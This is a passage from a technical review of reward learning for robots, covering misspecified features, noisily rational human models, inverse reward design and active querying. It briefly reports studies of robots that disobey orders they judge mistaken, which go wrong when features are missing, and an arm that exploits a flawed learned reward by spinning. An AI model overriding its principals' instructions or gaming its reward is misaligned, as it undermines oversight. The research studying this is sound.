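Another 12 people, aged 18 to 30 and from a university campus, tested the method in person. Ten had a technical background. The arm carried a cup to a table, either too high or at the wrong angle. Each fault appeared once with a robot that had the relevant feature and once with a robot that lacked it. Everyone taught both a robot that estimated β and one that kept it fixed, in random order and without knowing how either worked. The researchers first showed them the path to teach, so that everyone had the same goal.

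When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β brought its final behaviour closer to the desired path in terms of features (p = 0.001). The weights also wandered less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the two methods. In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but no significant difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood them. (That p-value doesn't match the printed statistic, F(1,7) = 9.15, which would give about 0.02.)

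This is decent evidence that the robot learns fewer wrong things, which is all that Bobu and colleagues claim. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright. The study found no difference when the features were right, but with only 12 people, that is weak evidence that the method has no drawback in that case. The thresholds also came from people making similar corrections to the same arm. A new task would need new calibration, which the researchers could not automate.

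### Obedience as a test of the features

A missing feature does more harm when the robot can refuse instructions. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person who orders one of ten actions at each step. The robot estimates her weights from her orders so far and takes the action that scores highest, even if she ordered another. Because people make mistakes, a robot with the right model can do better than one that always obeys.

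When its model was missing features, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Superfluous features made it more obedient than the correct model would have, but it still did better than a blindly obedient robot and eventually reached the best possible performance. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

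They also used obedience to test the robot's model. Suppose the robot chooses the weights that make her orders most probable, with a very generous limit on their size. After a single order, it can obey if some set of weights makes that order the best action. If no such weights exist, something is wrong with its model. For example, if the robot has only one feature and ten possible actions, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best. If her orders depend entirely on other things, they will fall among the other eight actions 80% of the time.

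The robot in the test always obeys the first ten orders and fits a separate set of weights to each one. If too many of the orders are not the best choice under the weights fitted to them, the robot keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

When the fit is poor, Milli's robot does what the person orders, while Bobu's doesn't learn from her. The coffee robot could do both by giving way to her hand on this trip and leaving its weights unchanged until it knows why she pushed.

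### A rich set of rewards can explain almost anything

Adding features, as recommended, weakens the obedience test. With nine or more features, each of ten randomly drawn actions is best under some list of weights, because ten random points in nine dimensions are all corners of the shape they span. A robot with nine of the ten features that matter would therefore pass the test every time.

Bobu and colleagues regard the same problem as perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. In the coffee example, β fell because the robot couldn't use negative weights. A robot that can use them may decide that she wants the arm near the laptop and high above the table. With the weights that fit best, her choice of the wide path has a 90% probability at β = 10, so the robot has no reason to lower β.

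The robot needs a different situation. Suppose the laptop and table are placed so that the wide path is 0.2 better for the laptop and 0.1 better for the table. She chooses the wide path again, but the weights that explained her first choice give the second a probability of only 10%. Under those weights, both choices together have a probability of 9%, compared with 25% if she had chosen at random. No other weights can do better than random either, because if they give the first choice a probability of $q$, they give the second $1 - q$, and the product $q(1 - q)$ is never more than 25%.

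Bobu and colleagues likewise conclude that only feedback from more varied situations can solve the problem. More feedback from the same situation would just make the robot more confident that she likes coffee near laptops.

### The model of the person may be wrong instead

Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a fault in the noisily rational model. Under that model, mistakes are likely mainly when two options are close in reward. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an alternative in which a person follows the model 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. Suppose she once picks the worse of two paths when the better one's reward is higher by 2 and β is 5. The probability of that answer is about 1 in 22,000 under the noisily rational model and 1 in 20 under the alternative. One careless answer could therefore sharply lower the robot's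 estimate of β even if the robot has every feature it needs.

Some of these errors distort the weights more than others. A wrong β on its own is nearly harmless. Milli and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the actions of a robot that uses the most probable weights given the orders alone, although it can change those of a robot that also uses prior beliefs. The reason, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a wrong β only rescales the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a wrong β is the only error the noisily rational model can contain if the learned reward must rank all ways of behaving exactly as the true one does.

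In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the human model leads to only a small error in the inferred weights. They show in their first theorem that it may not when actions are continuous. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true weights are far from those the learner infers. The proof constructs this person by changing her behaviour only at the actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, which seems reasonable.

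Their second theorem is more useful. Suppose that for both the real person and the model, the logarithm of an action's probability curves downward in the weights by at least some amount $c > 0$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat w - w^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\text{person} \,\Vert\, \text{model})\big]$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the weights. On the right, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the person's action probabilities differ from the model's, averaged over the situations she gets into. A better model of the person therefore lowers the upper bound on the error.

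The guarantee is weakest in the cases where it matters most for correcting a partly wrong reward. In a linear reward, $c$ approaches 0 if some combination of features hardly varies among the person's options, which makes the bound useless. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of weights fits the data best, whereas *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* allows for many rewards that produce the same behaviour. This difference helps explain the second paper's more pessimistic finding that even a tiny error in the model's discount rate can lead to a badly wrong reward.

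Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how their actions would turn out or were still learning the task. They also collected play from ten real people in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. In every case, a more accurate model of the person was associated with a more accurate inferred reward. That is encouraging, but the unknown part of the reward was a single number each time, such as the position of the landing pad, so the experiments couldn't show whether an error in the model of the person causes a fault in one feature to be attributed to another.

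### Wrong assumptions about what people could have done

The robot also has to make an assumption about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

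In the experiment, simulated people demonstrated routes across a grid with patches of lava to a robot that had a wrong list of the routes each person could have chosen. The experiment covered 24 cases for each type of error and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that had the right list.

| Best route available to | Robot's list compared with the person's | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
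| Both | Too short | 0.04 |
| Both | Too long | −0.04 |
| Both | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| Robot's list only | Too long | 0.23 |
| Robot's list only | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes about the options didn't matter. Freedman and colleagues prove that these mistakes cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from her own list and the robot's, and the two lists are as likely to be swapped as not. The large average in the last row comes from a few cases with very large losses, up to 24.7. In such cases, the robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants, because its list omits her worse options and includes better ones she never had, which makes her route the worst on the list.

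The lists in these cases were random, but a more realistic error also caused a loss. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. She demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed she had rejected the better route, and it lost 0.67. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst type of error less likely.

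They didn't estimate β, and doing so probably wouldn't have exposed the worst cases. The worst route on the list under the true reward is the best under the reversed reward. If a person demonstrates that route and the robot can represent the reversed reward, a high β fits the demonstration very well. An error about the person can therefore produce a confident wrong answer instead of a low β.

### Separating the two explanations

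*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that many combinations of a reward and a model of the person can explain the same behaviour, and that choosing the simplest combination doesn't generally find the right one. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known. For example, the coffee robot could ask her to carry an empty cup past the laptop with nobody nearby. If β is low there too, the model of the person is the more likely cause.

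Comparisons can also be checked without using any features. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, test whether a set of choices could have come from the noisily rational model if each item can have any score. A noisily rational person would pass this test no matter how many features the robot lacked. If her choices pass but no reward built from the robot's features fits them, a feature is probably missing or badly defined. If they fail, the model of the person is wrong. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extend the approach to other models of choice. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) addresses a looser requirement, that someone who usually prefers A to B and B to C also usually prefers A to C.

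The test needs many answers. If a person compares every pair among $n$ paths $k$ times, the smallest departure from the model that a test can reliably detect shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$. With ten paths, comparing each pair 20 times takes 900 answers. The test would also miss a consistent misjudgment, such as always underestimating distances, because the scores would include the same error.

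### A single β does not locate the fault

Several methods let β vary. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) makes it depend on the situation. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), which predicts where people will walk, lets it change over time. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) looks for further clues in when and where people intervene. These methods could reveal that the coffee robot's reward fits badly only near the person. That would be a useful hint, but many features change there at once, so it may not show which one is wrong.

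*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lists three ways in which a robot's features can be wrong. The robot may lack a relevant feature, track an irrelevant one, or define a feature too broadly or narrowly, for instance by avoiding only laptops when the person wants it to avoid all electronics. A missing feature and a badly defined one can lower β by the same amount. An irrelevant feature may not lower β at all, because the robot can use it to explain choices that had another cause. To narrow down the fault, the robot needs a measure for each feature. Merker and colleagues, for example, measure how widely each feature varies across demonstrations.

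## Finding which features are in error

To find the features responsible for a poor fit, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality parameter in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. The probability that a person demonstrates a trajectory ξ becomes

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \varphi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

where $\beta_i$ is how consistently she attends to feature $i$.

Only the product $\beta_i w_i$ affects the demonstrations, where $\beta_i$ is how reliably the demonstrator acts on feature $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight she gives it. If she cares about the distance from her own body but isn't watching it, $\beta_i$ might be 0 and $w_i$ might be 1. If she would act on it reliably but has no preference, $\beta_i$ might be 5 and $w_i$ might be 0. The product is 0 in both cases, so the demonstrations can show which features have a small product, but not whether she was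 inattentive or indifferent to them.

### Measuring how much each feature varies

Merker and colleagues compute the variance of each feature across the demonstrations and treat a high variance as a sign that the user may not have attended to that feature. If she takes care to keep the cup upright, its angle will be much the same in every demonstration, while a distance she isn't watching will depend on where the arm started and how she happened to move.

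What counts as high variance differs between features, so they simulate what to expect. For every subset of the features, they simulate a demonstrator who attends only to that subset, with β = 80 for each feature in it and 0 for the rest. Each simulated demonstrator gives 20 demonstrations. From these they repeatedly draw ten at random and record the variance of each feature, separating the results by whether the demonstrator attended to it. This gives two reference distributions per feature, which chi-squared distributions fit approximately.

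The following figures are invented to show how the comparison works. Suppose that over ten demonstrations the expected variance of the distance from the person is 0.02 if the user attends to it and 0.08 if she doesn't. If the distances are normally distributed, nine times the observed variance $s^2$ divided by the expected one follows a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom. The odds in favour of "not attended" are then

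$$\frac{P(s^2 \mid \text{not attended})}{P(s^2 \mid \text{attended})} = \left(\frac{0.02}{0.08}\right)^{9/2} \exp\left(\frac{9\,s^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.08}\right)\right)$$

An observed variance of 0.05 favours "not attended" by about 9 to 1, while 0.03 favours "attended" by about 3 to 1. The odds are even at about 0.037. If the robot flags every feature whose variance is above that value, its error rates depend heavily on how many demonstrations it has.

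| Demonstrations | Chance of flagging an attended feature | Chance of missing an ignored one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 37% |
| 5 | 12% | 24% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 1% | 2% |

These rates are for people who either attend fully to a feature or ignore it. Someone who half attends, with an expected variance of 0.04, would be flagged about half the time.

### From single features to sets of features

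Merker and colleagues compare whole sets of possibly neglected features. They treat the variances as independent once it is fixed which features the person attended to, so the likelihood of a set is the product of the likelihoods for each feature:

$$P(H \mid s_1^2, \dots, s_k^2) \propto P(H) \prod_{i \in H} P(s_i^2 \mid \text{not attended}) \prod_{i \notin H} P(s_i^2 \mid \text{attended})$$

Here $H$ is the set of neglected features. Suppose the invented reference values apply to all four features of the coffee task, and the observed variances are 0.02 for the cup and the table, 0.03 for the laptop and 0.05 for the person. If every set is equally likely beforehand, there is a 62% probability that the user neglected only the distance from the person, a 19% probability that she neglected both the person and the laptop, and a 7% probability that she neglected nothing.

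The robot acts only on the most probable set. Here it would ask about the person but not the laptop, even though there is nearly a one in four chance that the user neglected the laptop too. A robot that kept all the probabilities could come back to the laptop later.

Irrelevant features complicate the search because they also vary widely. For example, people carrying coffee don't keep a steady distance from a fork. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues filter out such features by describing the task to GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, and asking about one feature at a time. They ask whether a typical person would expect a clearly bad outcome if the robot ignored the feature, and instruct the model to answer no when this is unclear. The robot then drops every feature that gets a no. Together, the variance test and this filter sort features into well taught, underspecified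 and irrelevant.

The filter is a guess about the weight, which the demonstrations couldn't determine. It is probably a good guess for forks. But it is based on typical people, so the robot may never ask a user about an unusual wish, such as keeping the cup away from a bowl that belonged to her grandmother. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first name the doubtful features and ask whether they matter. That would catch such wishes if the robot asked before filtering.

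### The diagnosis in simulation

Merker and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. The simulated user gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the four relevant features, and the robot could then request up to five more about features of its choice. For the flagged features, the robot used a low β when learning from the first ten demonstrations and a high β when learning from the new ones. The score was the true reward of the 20 test paths that the learned reward ranked highest, scaled by the range of true rewards in the test set.

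They compared this with two robots that asked about random features. One chose again for each demonstration, and the other chose once at the start. They also included an "oracle" that always asked about the features the user had actually ignored. With one feature ignored, the variance method did better than both random robots for each of the four features and came close to the oracle. With two ignored, it also did better than the random robots for all six pairs, though the size of the gain depended on the pair.

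When the ignored feature was height above the table, the robot scored well before it had asked for any input, because paths that were good for the cup, the laptop and the person happened to be good for the table too. The variance test measures how little the robot has learned about a feature, not how much harm that ignorance does. A robot that can ask only a few questions would do better to start with the features whose weights could change its choice of path.

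The researchers then added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which the simulated user didn't care about. When the language model removed irrelevant features first, the robot matched or beat the random robots in every case. The user's wishes were conventional, so the test didn't cover cases where the filter was likely to be wrong.

The results support asking about the right features, but they are a lenient test of the diagnosis because the simulated user followed the same kind of model that produced the reference distributions, with strong attention to some features and none to others. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that a real person's attention can shift even within one demonstration. Their study with real people doesn't test the diagnosis, because the robot's explanations always named the correct feature.

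### Features that are steady but wrong

The variance test has a blind spot for anything a person teaches consistently but wrongly. Suppose the user guides the arm past the laptop at the same short distance every time because that is the easiest reach for her. If the variance is 0.01, the invented figures give odds of about 95 to 1 that she was attending to the laptop, and the robot will trust what she showed it. No other statistic from the same demonstrations would help much, since a person who really wanted the cup near the laptop could have given identical ones. (The same difficulty affects language models when the people who judge their answers share the error.)

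A feature can also be steady because of the scene. If the laptop always stood at the far end of a long table, the arm's distance from it would hardly change whatever the user did. This steadiness would look like careful attention by the user if the reference distribution came from more varied scenes. If the robot simulated only the scenes the user had worked in, the reference distribution would nearly match the one from the demonstrations. The odds would then stay close to even, as they should, because the demonstrations contain almost no information about the laptop.

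### Features that made no difference when the reward was written

A reward that a designer writes by hand has the same weakness, since she tests it only in the situations she thinks of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat such a reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind. They assume that she is likely to choose a proxy if it produces good behaviour there:

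$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^* \cdot \varphi(\xi) \,\big|\, \xi \sim \pi(\tilde w)\,\big]\Big)$$

The proxy weights are $\tilde w$, the true weights are $w^*$, and $\pi(\tilde w)$ is the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment. The parameter β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

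In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward contains no penalty for it. Her training map has no lava either, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns a good deal from her reward about the weight on grass, but nothing about the weight on lava. It has reason to suspect the weights that remain uncertain, such as the one on lava.

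The variance test doesn't flag a feature that never changes, whereas inverse reward design treats that feature's weight as uncertain. For example, the coffee robot's designer may have written its reward in a laboratory where nobody stood near the table. A weight of 0 on distance from the person would have worked perfectly there, so the robot should not conclude from it that distance from people doesn't matter.

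Working out how likely the designer was to choose her proxy takes a lot of computation, because the robot must compare it with all the others she could have chosen and plan a route for each. To reduce the computation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either use a sample of proxies or treat the behaviour that her proxy produces as if she had demonstrated it. In the second method, a higher β has the same effect as more demonstrations.

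### Planning around an unknown weight

The robot can protect itself before anyone has settled the doubtful weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights from the robot's probabilities and choose the path whose worst score under any of them is highest:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_1, \dots, w_N\}} w \cdot \varphi(\xi)$$

Suppose that each step has a reward of −1, a short route crosses one patch of lava, and a detour takes two extra steps. The sampled weights on lava are −5, 0 and 5. A robot that plans only for the average weight ignores this uncertainty. It treats lava as worth 0 and takes the short route, which saves two steps. A cautious robot takes the detour, accepting a certain loss of 2 to avoid a possible loss of 5.

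Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every value of a feature can change which path has the best worst case. Of the three reference points tested, the average features of behaviour in the training environment worked best. Taking the worst weights separately at each step also helped, since a small sample might not include one list of weights that is pessimistic about every terrain. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights.

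The experiments used small simulated maps, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simpler versions, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain. In the harder ones, it received 50 numbers for each square, with no feature for lava, and the designer's proxy reward was based only on examples of dirt, grass and target. Cautious robots entered the lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. All the methods did worse when the proxy depended on a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for the target.

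Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the proxies themselves, in some conditions at random, instead of using real designers. They acknowledge that their model doesn't cover designers who make systematic mistakes. The robot's caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, just as it avoids lava. This seems an acceptable trade-off for a while around people and hot coffee, but a robot that never resolves its doubts would become less useful with each new object in the room. The researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the main remedy.

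### Asking the designer to compare rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) develops those questions. In its example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys flights. She adjusts its reward until it picks the best available flight, a $7 nonstop, and doesn't notice that she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights. The finished reward shows only which flight she likes best, not how she would choose between a cheap overnight flight and a more expensive daytime one.

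The assistant can find out by asking Alice to choose between two wrong rewards, neither of which penalises layovers. With one, the assistant would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. Alice picks the second, so the assistant learns that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight, although neither flight is the one she wants. Mindermann and colleagues choose each question to give as much information as possible about the true reward. They also try a version in which the designer sets the weights of only a few features while the others stay fixed, so that the question is about particular weights.

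They tested this with simulated designers, on flights with 20 features each and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. Even random questions led to better choices in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions, provided each question offered only a few rewards. Well-chosen questions did better still. Setting just one weight at a time was effective.

The robot's own uncertainty can be misleading. In one case, the true reward included interactions between features but the robot assumed a linear reward, and it became confident yet still performed badly in new environments.

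The method also requires the training environment to contain the feature. Alice's list of flights included overnight ones, so a question could involve them. Mindermann and colleagues concede that they can't infer a weight for something that never appears, such as the lava, and propose designing new environments that include it.

### Features that change together

Features can vary a great deal and still be impossible to separate. If the laptop always stands directly in front of the person, the arm's distances from the two rise and fall by the same amount. Weights of 1 and 1 would then rank all paths the same way as weights of 2 and 0, so the data determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it. The variance test also fails here, because a user who watches only the laptop will keep both distances steady, and the robot will infer that she attended to both. Merker and colleagues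 list the assumption of independent variances among the limits of their method.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites an example from the computer game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, so a system learning to play can mistake running right for the goal, which is to get the coin.

With a linear reward, the robot can detect such pairs by checking which features are correlated in its data. For neural-network rewards, Tien and colleagues measure how much the score changes when each input changes slightly, and how widely that input ranges while a robot maximises the reward.

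The check explained a failure in one of their simulated tasks, in which a two-jointed arm had to reach a target. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of unseen comparisons correctly, but the arm trained on it folded up and spun. Faster movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the network had given speed a small positive weight. Spinning raised the speed so far beyond its usual range that, despite the small weight, the reward for speed exceeded the reward for reaching the target. A search for faulty features should therefore consider both the size of each feature's weight and how far optimisation can push the feature's value.

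More comparisons helped much less than one might expect, as the success rates show.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | 97% |

The extra comparisons came from the same kinds of behaviour, so they seldom separated features that had previously occurred together. Tien and colleagues also tried adding comparisons of the robot's latest behaviour over 50 rounds. The reward still failed, a less encouraging result than Ziegler and colleagues had with summaries. Tien and colleagues call this experiment preliminary, and it doesn't rule out that better-chosen comparisons could work.

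Removing irrelevant inputs helped the reaching arm, and performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help with feeding, because the signed difference between spoon and mouth is relevant to the task, and the network had simply used it incorrectly. A filter that selects features by relevance, like the one based on GPT-5.2, would have kept this feature.

A suspicious weight may also result from a fault elsewhere. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the feeding reward's inputs, the reward put more weight on a joint angle and on parts of the arm's action that had no bearing on the true reward. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the reward included the food. Deleting the weight on the joint angle would not have supplied the missing information. The experiments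 used no human judges, so they show that this confusion can arise without human bias, but not how often it arises with real people.

### Asking people about a changed scene

People who watch a robot fail often can't say which feature is at fault. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) asked five people to pick out the relevant aspects of a scene after watching a simulated arm fail to put an object in the right place. None did better than chance.

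Their remedy is to show people a scene in which the robot would have succeeded. A user sees the robot fail and demonstrates what it should have done. A program then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot's own actions match hers:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ (\text{number of changes in } \Delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad |a_t^{\Delta} - a_t^{\text{user}}| < \epsilon \ \text{ at every step } t$$

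Here $\Delta$ is a set of changes, $a_t^{\Delta}$ is the robot's action in the changed scene and $a_t^{\text{user}}$ is the user's action. If a robot crashes while fetching a glass mug but would have succeeded with a ceramic one, the program shows the user both scenes and asks whether the material should matter. If she says it shouldn't, the program makes copies of her demonstration with mugs of other materials and trains the robot on all the copies.

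The method corrects the robot's behaviour directly and doesn't estimate a reward, but the question it produces would work for the coffee robot. That robot passes close to the person but keeps away from laptops, so the smallest change that would make it take the wide path is to replace her with a laptop. She then only has to say whether the robot is right to treat people and laptops differently.

Twenty people took part in the main study, each with 12 simulated tasks in three settings. They identified the cause of failure significantly more often when they saw the changed scene (p < 0.001 in every setting), and the gain was largest in the setting with the most shapes and colours to choose from. Peng and colleagues call this a comparison between separate groups, but also describe showing people the changed scene after they had answered once without it. If so, some of the gain may come from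 a second look. An ideal demonstrator, rather than the participants, supplied the correct behaviour, which probably made the changed scenes more accurate than they would be in practice.

The participants also had to recognise when a change involved something that mattered to the task. If the task was to go to the blue object, for example, colour mattered even if the robot would have succeeded with a red one. People correctly rejected such changes 79% of the time. Wrongly accepting one could do real damage, because the program would then train the robot to ignore something the user cared about.

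The program can only try changes from a list of concepts it already has, and it needs a way to edit the scene to show them. Peng and colleagues let people answer that the cause was not on the list. That answer is correct when the robot is missing a feature, but someone still has to work out what the feature is.

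## Asking people about the doubtful features

Once the coffee robot suspects that its weight on distance from the person is wrong, it needs new information from her. It can ask her to demonstrate the task again, choose between two paths, or say which features matter. She can also move objects around until the robot's path suits her, or the robot can rearrange the scene to make its questions clearer. All of these methods require the robot to have the feature already.

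### New demonstrations

Merker and colleagues tested demonstrations in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Twelve people guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug to the edge of a table. The robot started with a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected the distance from either a person or a laptop, then requested three more using one of three methods. It either gave no guidance, performed its current best path first, or named the feature it was uncertain about and asked the participant to focus on that. Every participant tried all three methods, in a balanced order, and knew that all four features of the task mattered.

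The researchers scored each learned reward as they had in their simulations. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot. Naming the feature was clearly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but the gain was only about 2% of the range of true rewards among the test paths.

The gain also depends on which demonstrations the robot used to learn each feature. As in the simulations, it relied on the old ones for every feature except the neglected one, and on the new ones mainly for that feature. Suppose each feature is normally distributed over all possible paths, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that when the user attends to a feature, its average in her demonstrations rises to its true weight, here 1. She gives ten demonstrations in which she attends to the laptop and ignores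 her own distance from the arm, then three in which she does the opposite. A robot that treats all 13 alike infers a weight of 10/13, or 0.77, for the laptop and 3/13, or 0.23, for the person, so it lowers a correct weight and barely corrects the wrong one. A robot that learns about the laptop only from the first ten and about the person only from the last three gets both weights right.

The study's results were similar. When the researchers weighted all demonstrations equally, the ones people gave after hearing the feature's name lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as the others did. When they applied the special weighting to all three methods, the differences between the methods were no longer significant. On average, naming the feature hardly changed how far people kept the arm from the named object. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from linking each demonstration to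 a particular feature. But the robot can only assume that link if it has told people which feature to attend to, since participants often misidentified the neglected feature after watching the robot's own path.

People who focus on one feature are also less careful about the others. When the robot asked about distance from the person, the arm's distance from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much between participants as it did without guidance. This variation is damaging unless the robot ignores the laptop in those demonstrations.

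Participants also read the request in two ways. Some showed the robot a safe working distance from the named object, while others moved the arm as far away as they could. Naming a feature can draw someone's attention to it without making clear what they should show the robot. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a visualisation of the intended behaviour.

### Comparisons, starting from an edited belief

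*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) proposes forming a rough belief about the reward function from demonstrations, then refining it with comparisons. It combines the two because good demonstrations are hard to get and comparisons are a slow way to learn, since each answer only picks one of two options.

This works badly if the demonstrations neglected a feature, because the robot then starts confident about a weight it has no good evidence for. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues edit the robot's belief about the weights before asking any questions. They summarise the belief as a normal distribution, with a mean for each weight and a precision, which is the inverse of the variance. Then they use the diagnosis from the demonstrations to divide the features into three blocks.

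| Features | Mean of the weight | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Kept | Kept |
| Underspecified | No preferred value | 0, so the belief is flat |
| Irrelevant | 0 | Up to the median precision of the well-taught features |

The language model that filters out irrelevant features answers ten times about each one, and the precision is lower if its answers are divided.

Suppose the demonstrations left the coffee robot with a weight of 0.5 on the laptop, 0 on the person and 0.2 on an apple, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true weight on the person is 0.5, the robot's estimate is off by five standard deviations, and it would take many corrections to move it that far. After the edit, the robot keeps its estimate for the laptop, treats the weight on the person as unknown, and expects the weight on the apple to be close to 0.

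### Choosing which paths to show

The robot picks the pair of paths whose answer should tell it the most about the weights:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. The formula subtracts the second term, which is high when the choice would be difficult even for someone with known weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* describes this as balancing what a correct answer would teach against how confidently the person can give one.

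The near and wide paths from earlier make a good question. If the robot gives even odds to the true weights and its own, and β is 5, her choice gives the robot 0.46 bits of information. A pair that differs only in distance from her, 0.1 against 0.9, gives it 0.26 bits. The second pair is less informative, even though it isolates the doubtful feature, because the robot's weight of 0 on that feature predicts that she will choose at random. On the near and wide paths, the robot's weights predict the opposite of what the true weights predict.

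An older criterion called volume removal lacks the second term. It gives its highest score to a question that compares two identical paths, because the robot expects either answer equally often, even though the person would only be guessing. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that volume removal sometimes fails to find informative questions.

With the edited belief, the robot is most uncertain about the doubtful features, so the pairs with the highest information gain are the ones that test those features. The robot therefore doesn't need a separate rule for asking about them.

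Merker and colleagues compared this with standard active learning, which starts from the unedited belief, in two simulated scenes, the earlier coffee scene and one where the arm carried a utensil near a stove and a person. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, scores with the edited belief were 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the utensil's distance from the person and whether it pointed at the person.

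The edit can also do harm if the robot wrongly flags a well-taught feature, because it then discards what it had learned about that feature and has to relearn it. In simulation, robots that made this mistake initially performed worse than those with the correct diagnosis.

Comparisons are riskier when the person's reason for an answer involves a feature the robot lacks. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and then ten comparisons. A robot that lacked one of the three relevant features got worse as it received more comparisons, because it attributed every answer to the two features it had.

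### Telling people what to compare

Merker and colleagues also have the robot explain its question by telling the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance from the laptop, and asking her to focus on it. The robot then assumes that only the named feature affects her answer and sets β to 0 for the other features.

Another 12 people tested the edited belief and the explanation, separately and together. They answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under each of the four conditions. The researchers showed the paths in simulation because letting a real arm perform arbitrary ones would be unsafe, and a safety filter would have left only acceptable paths to compare.

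The edited belief (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001) and the explanation (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001) each improved the learned reward by a large amount. Either one alone did about as well as the other, but together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (F(1,11) = 15.33, p = 0.002).

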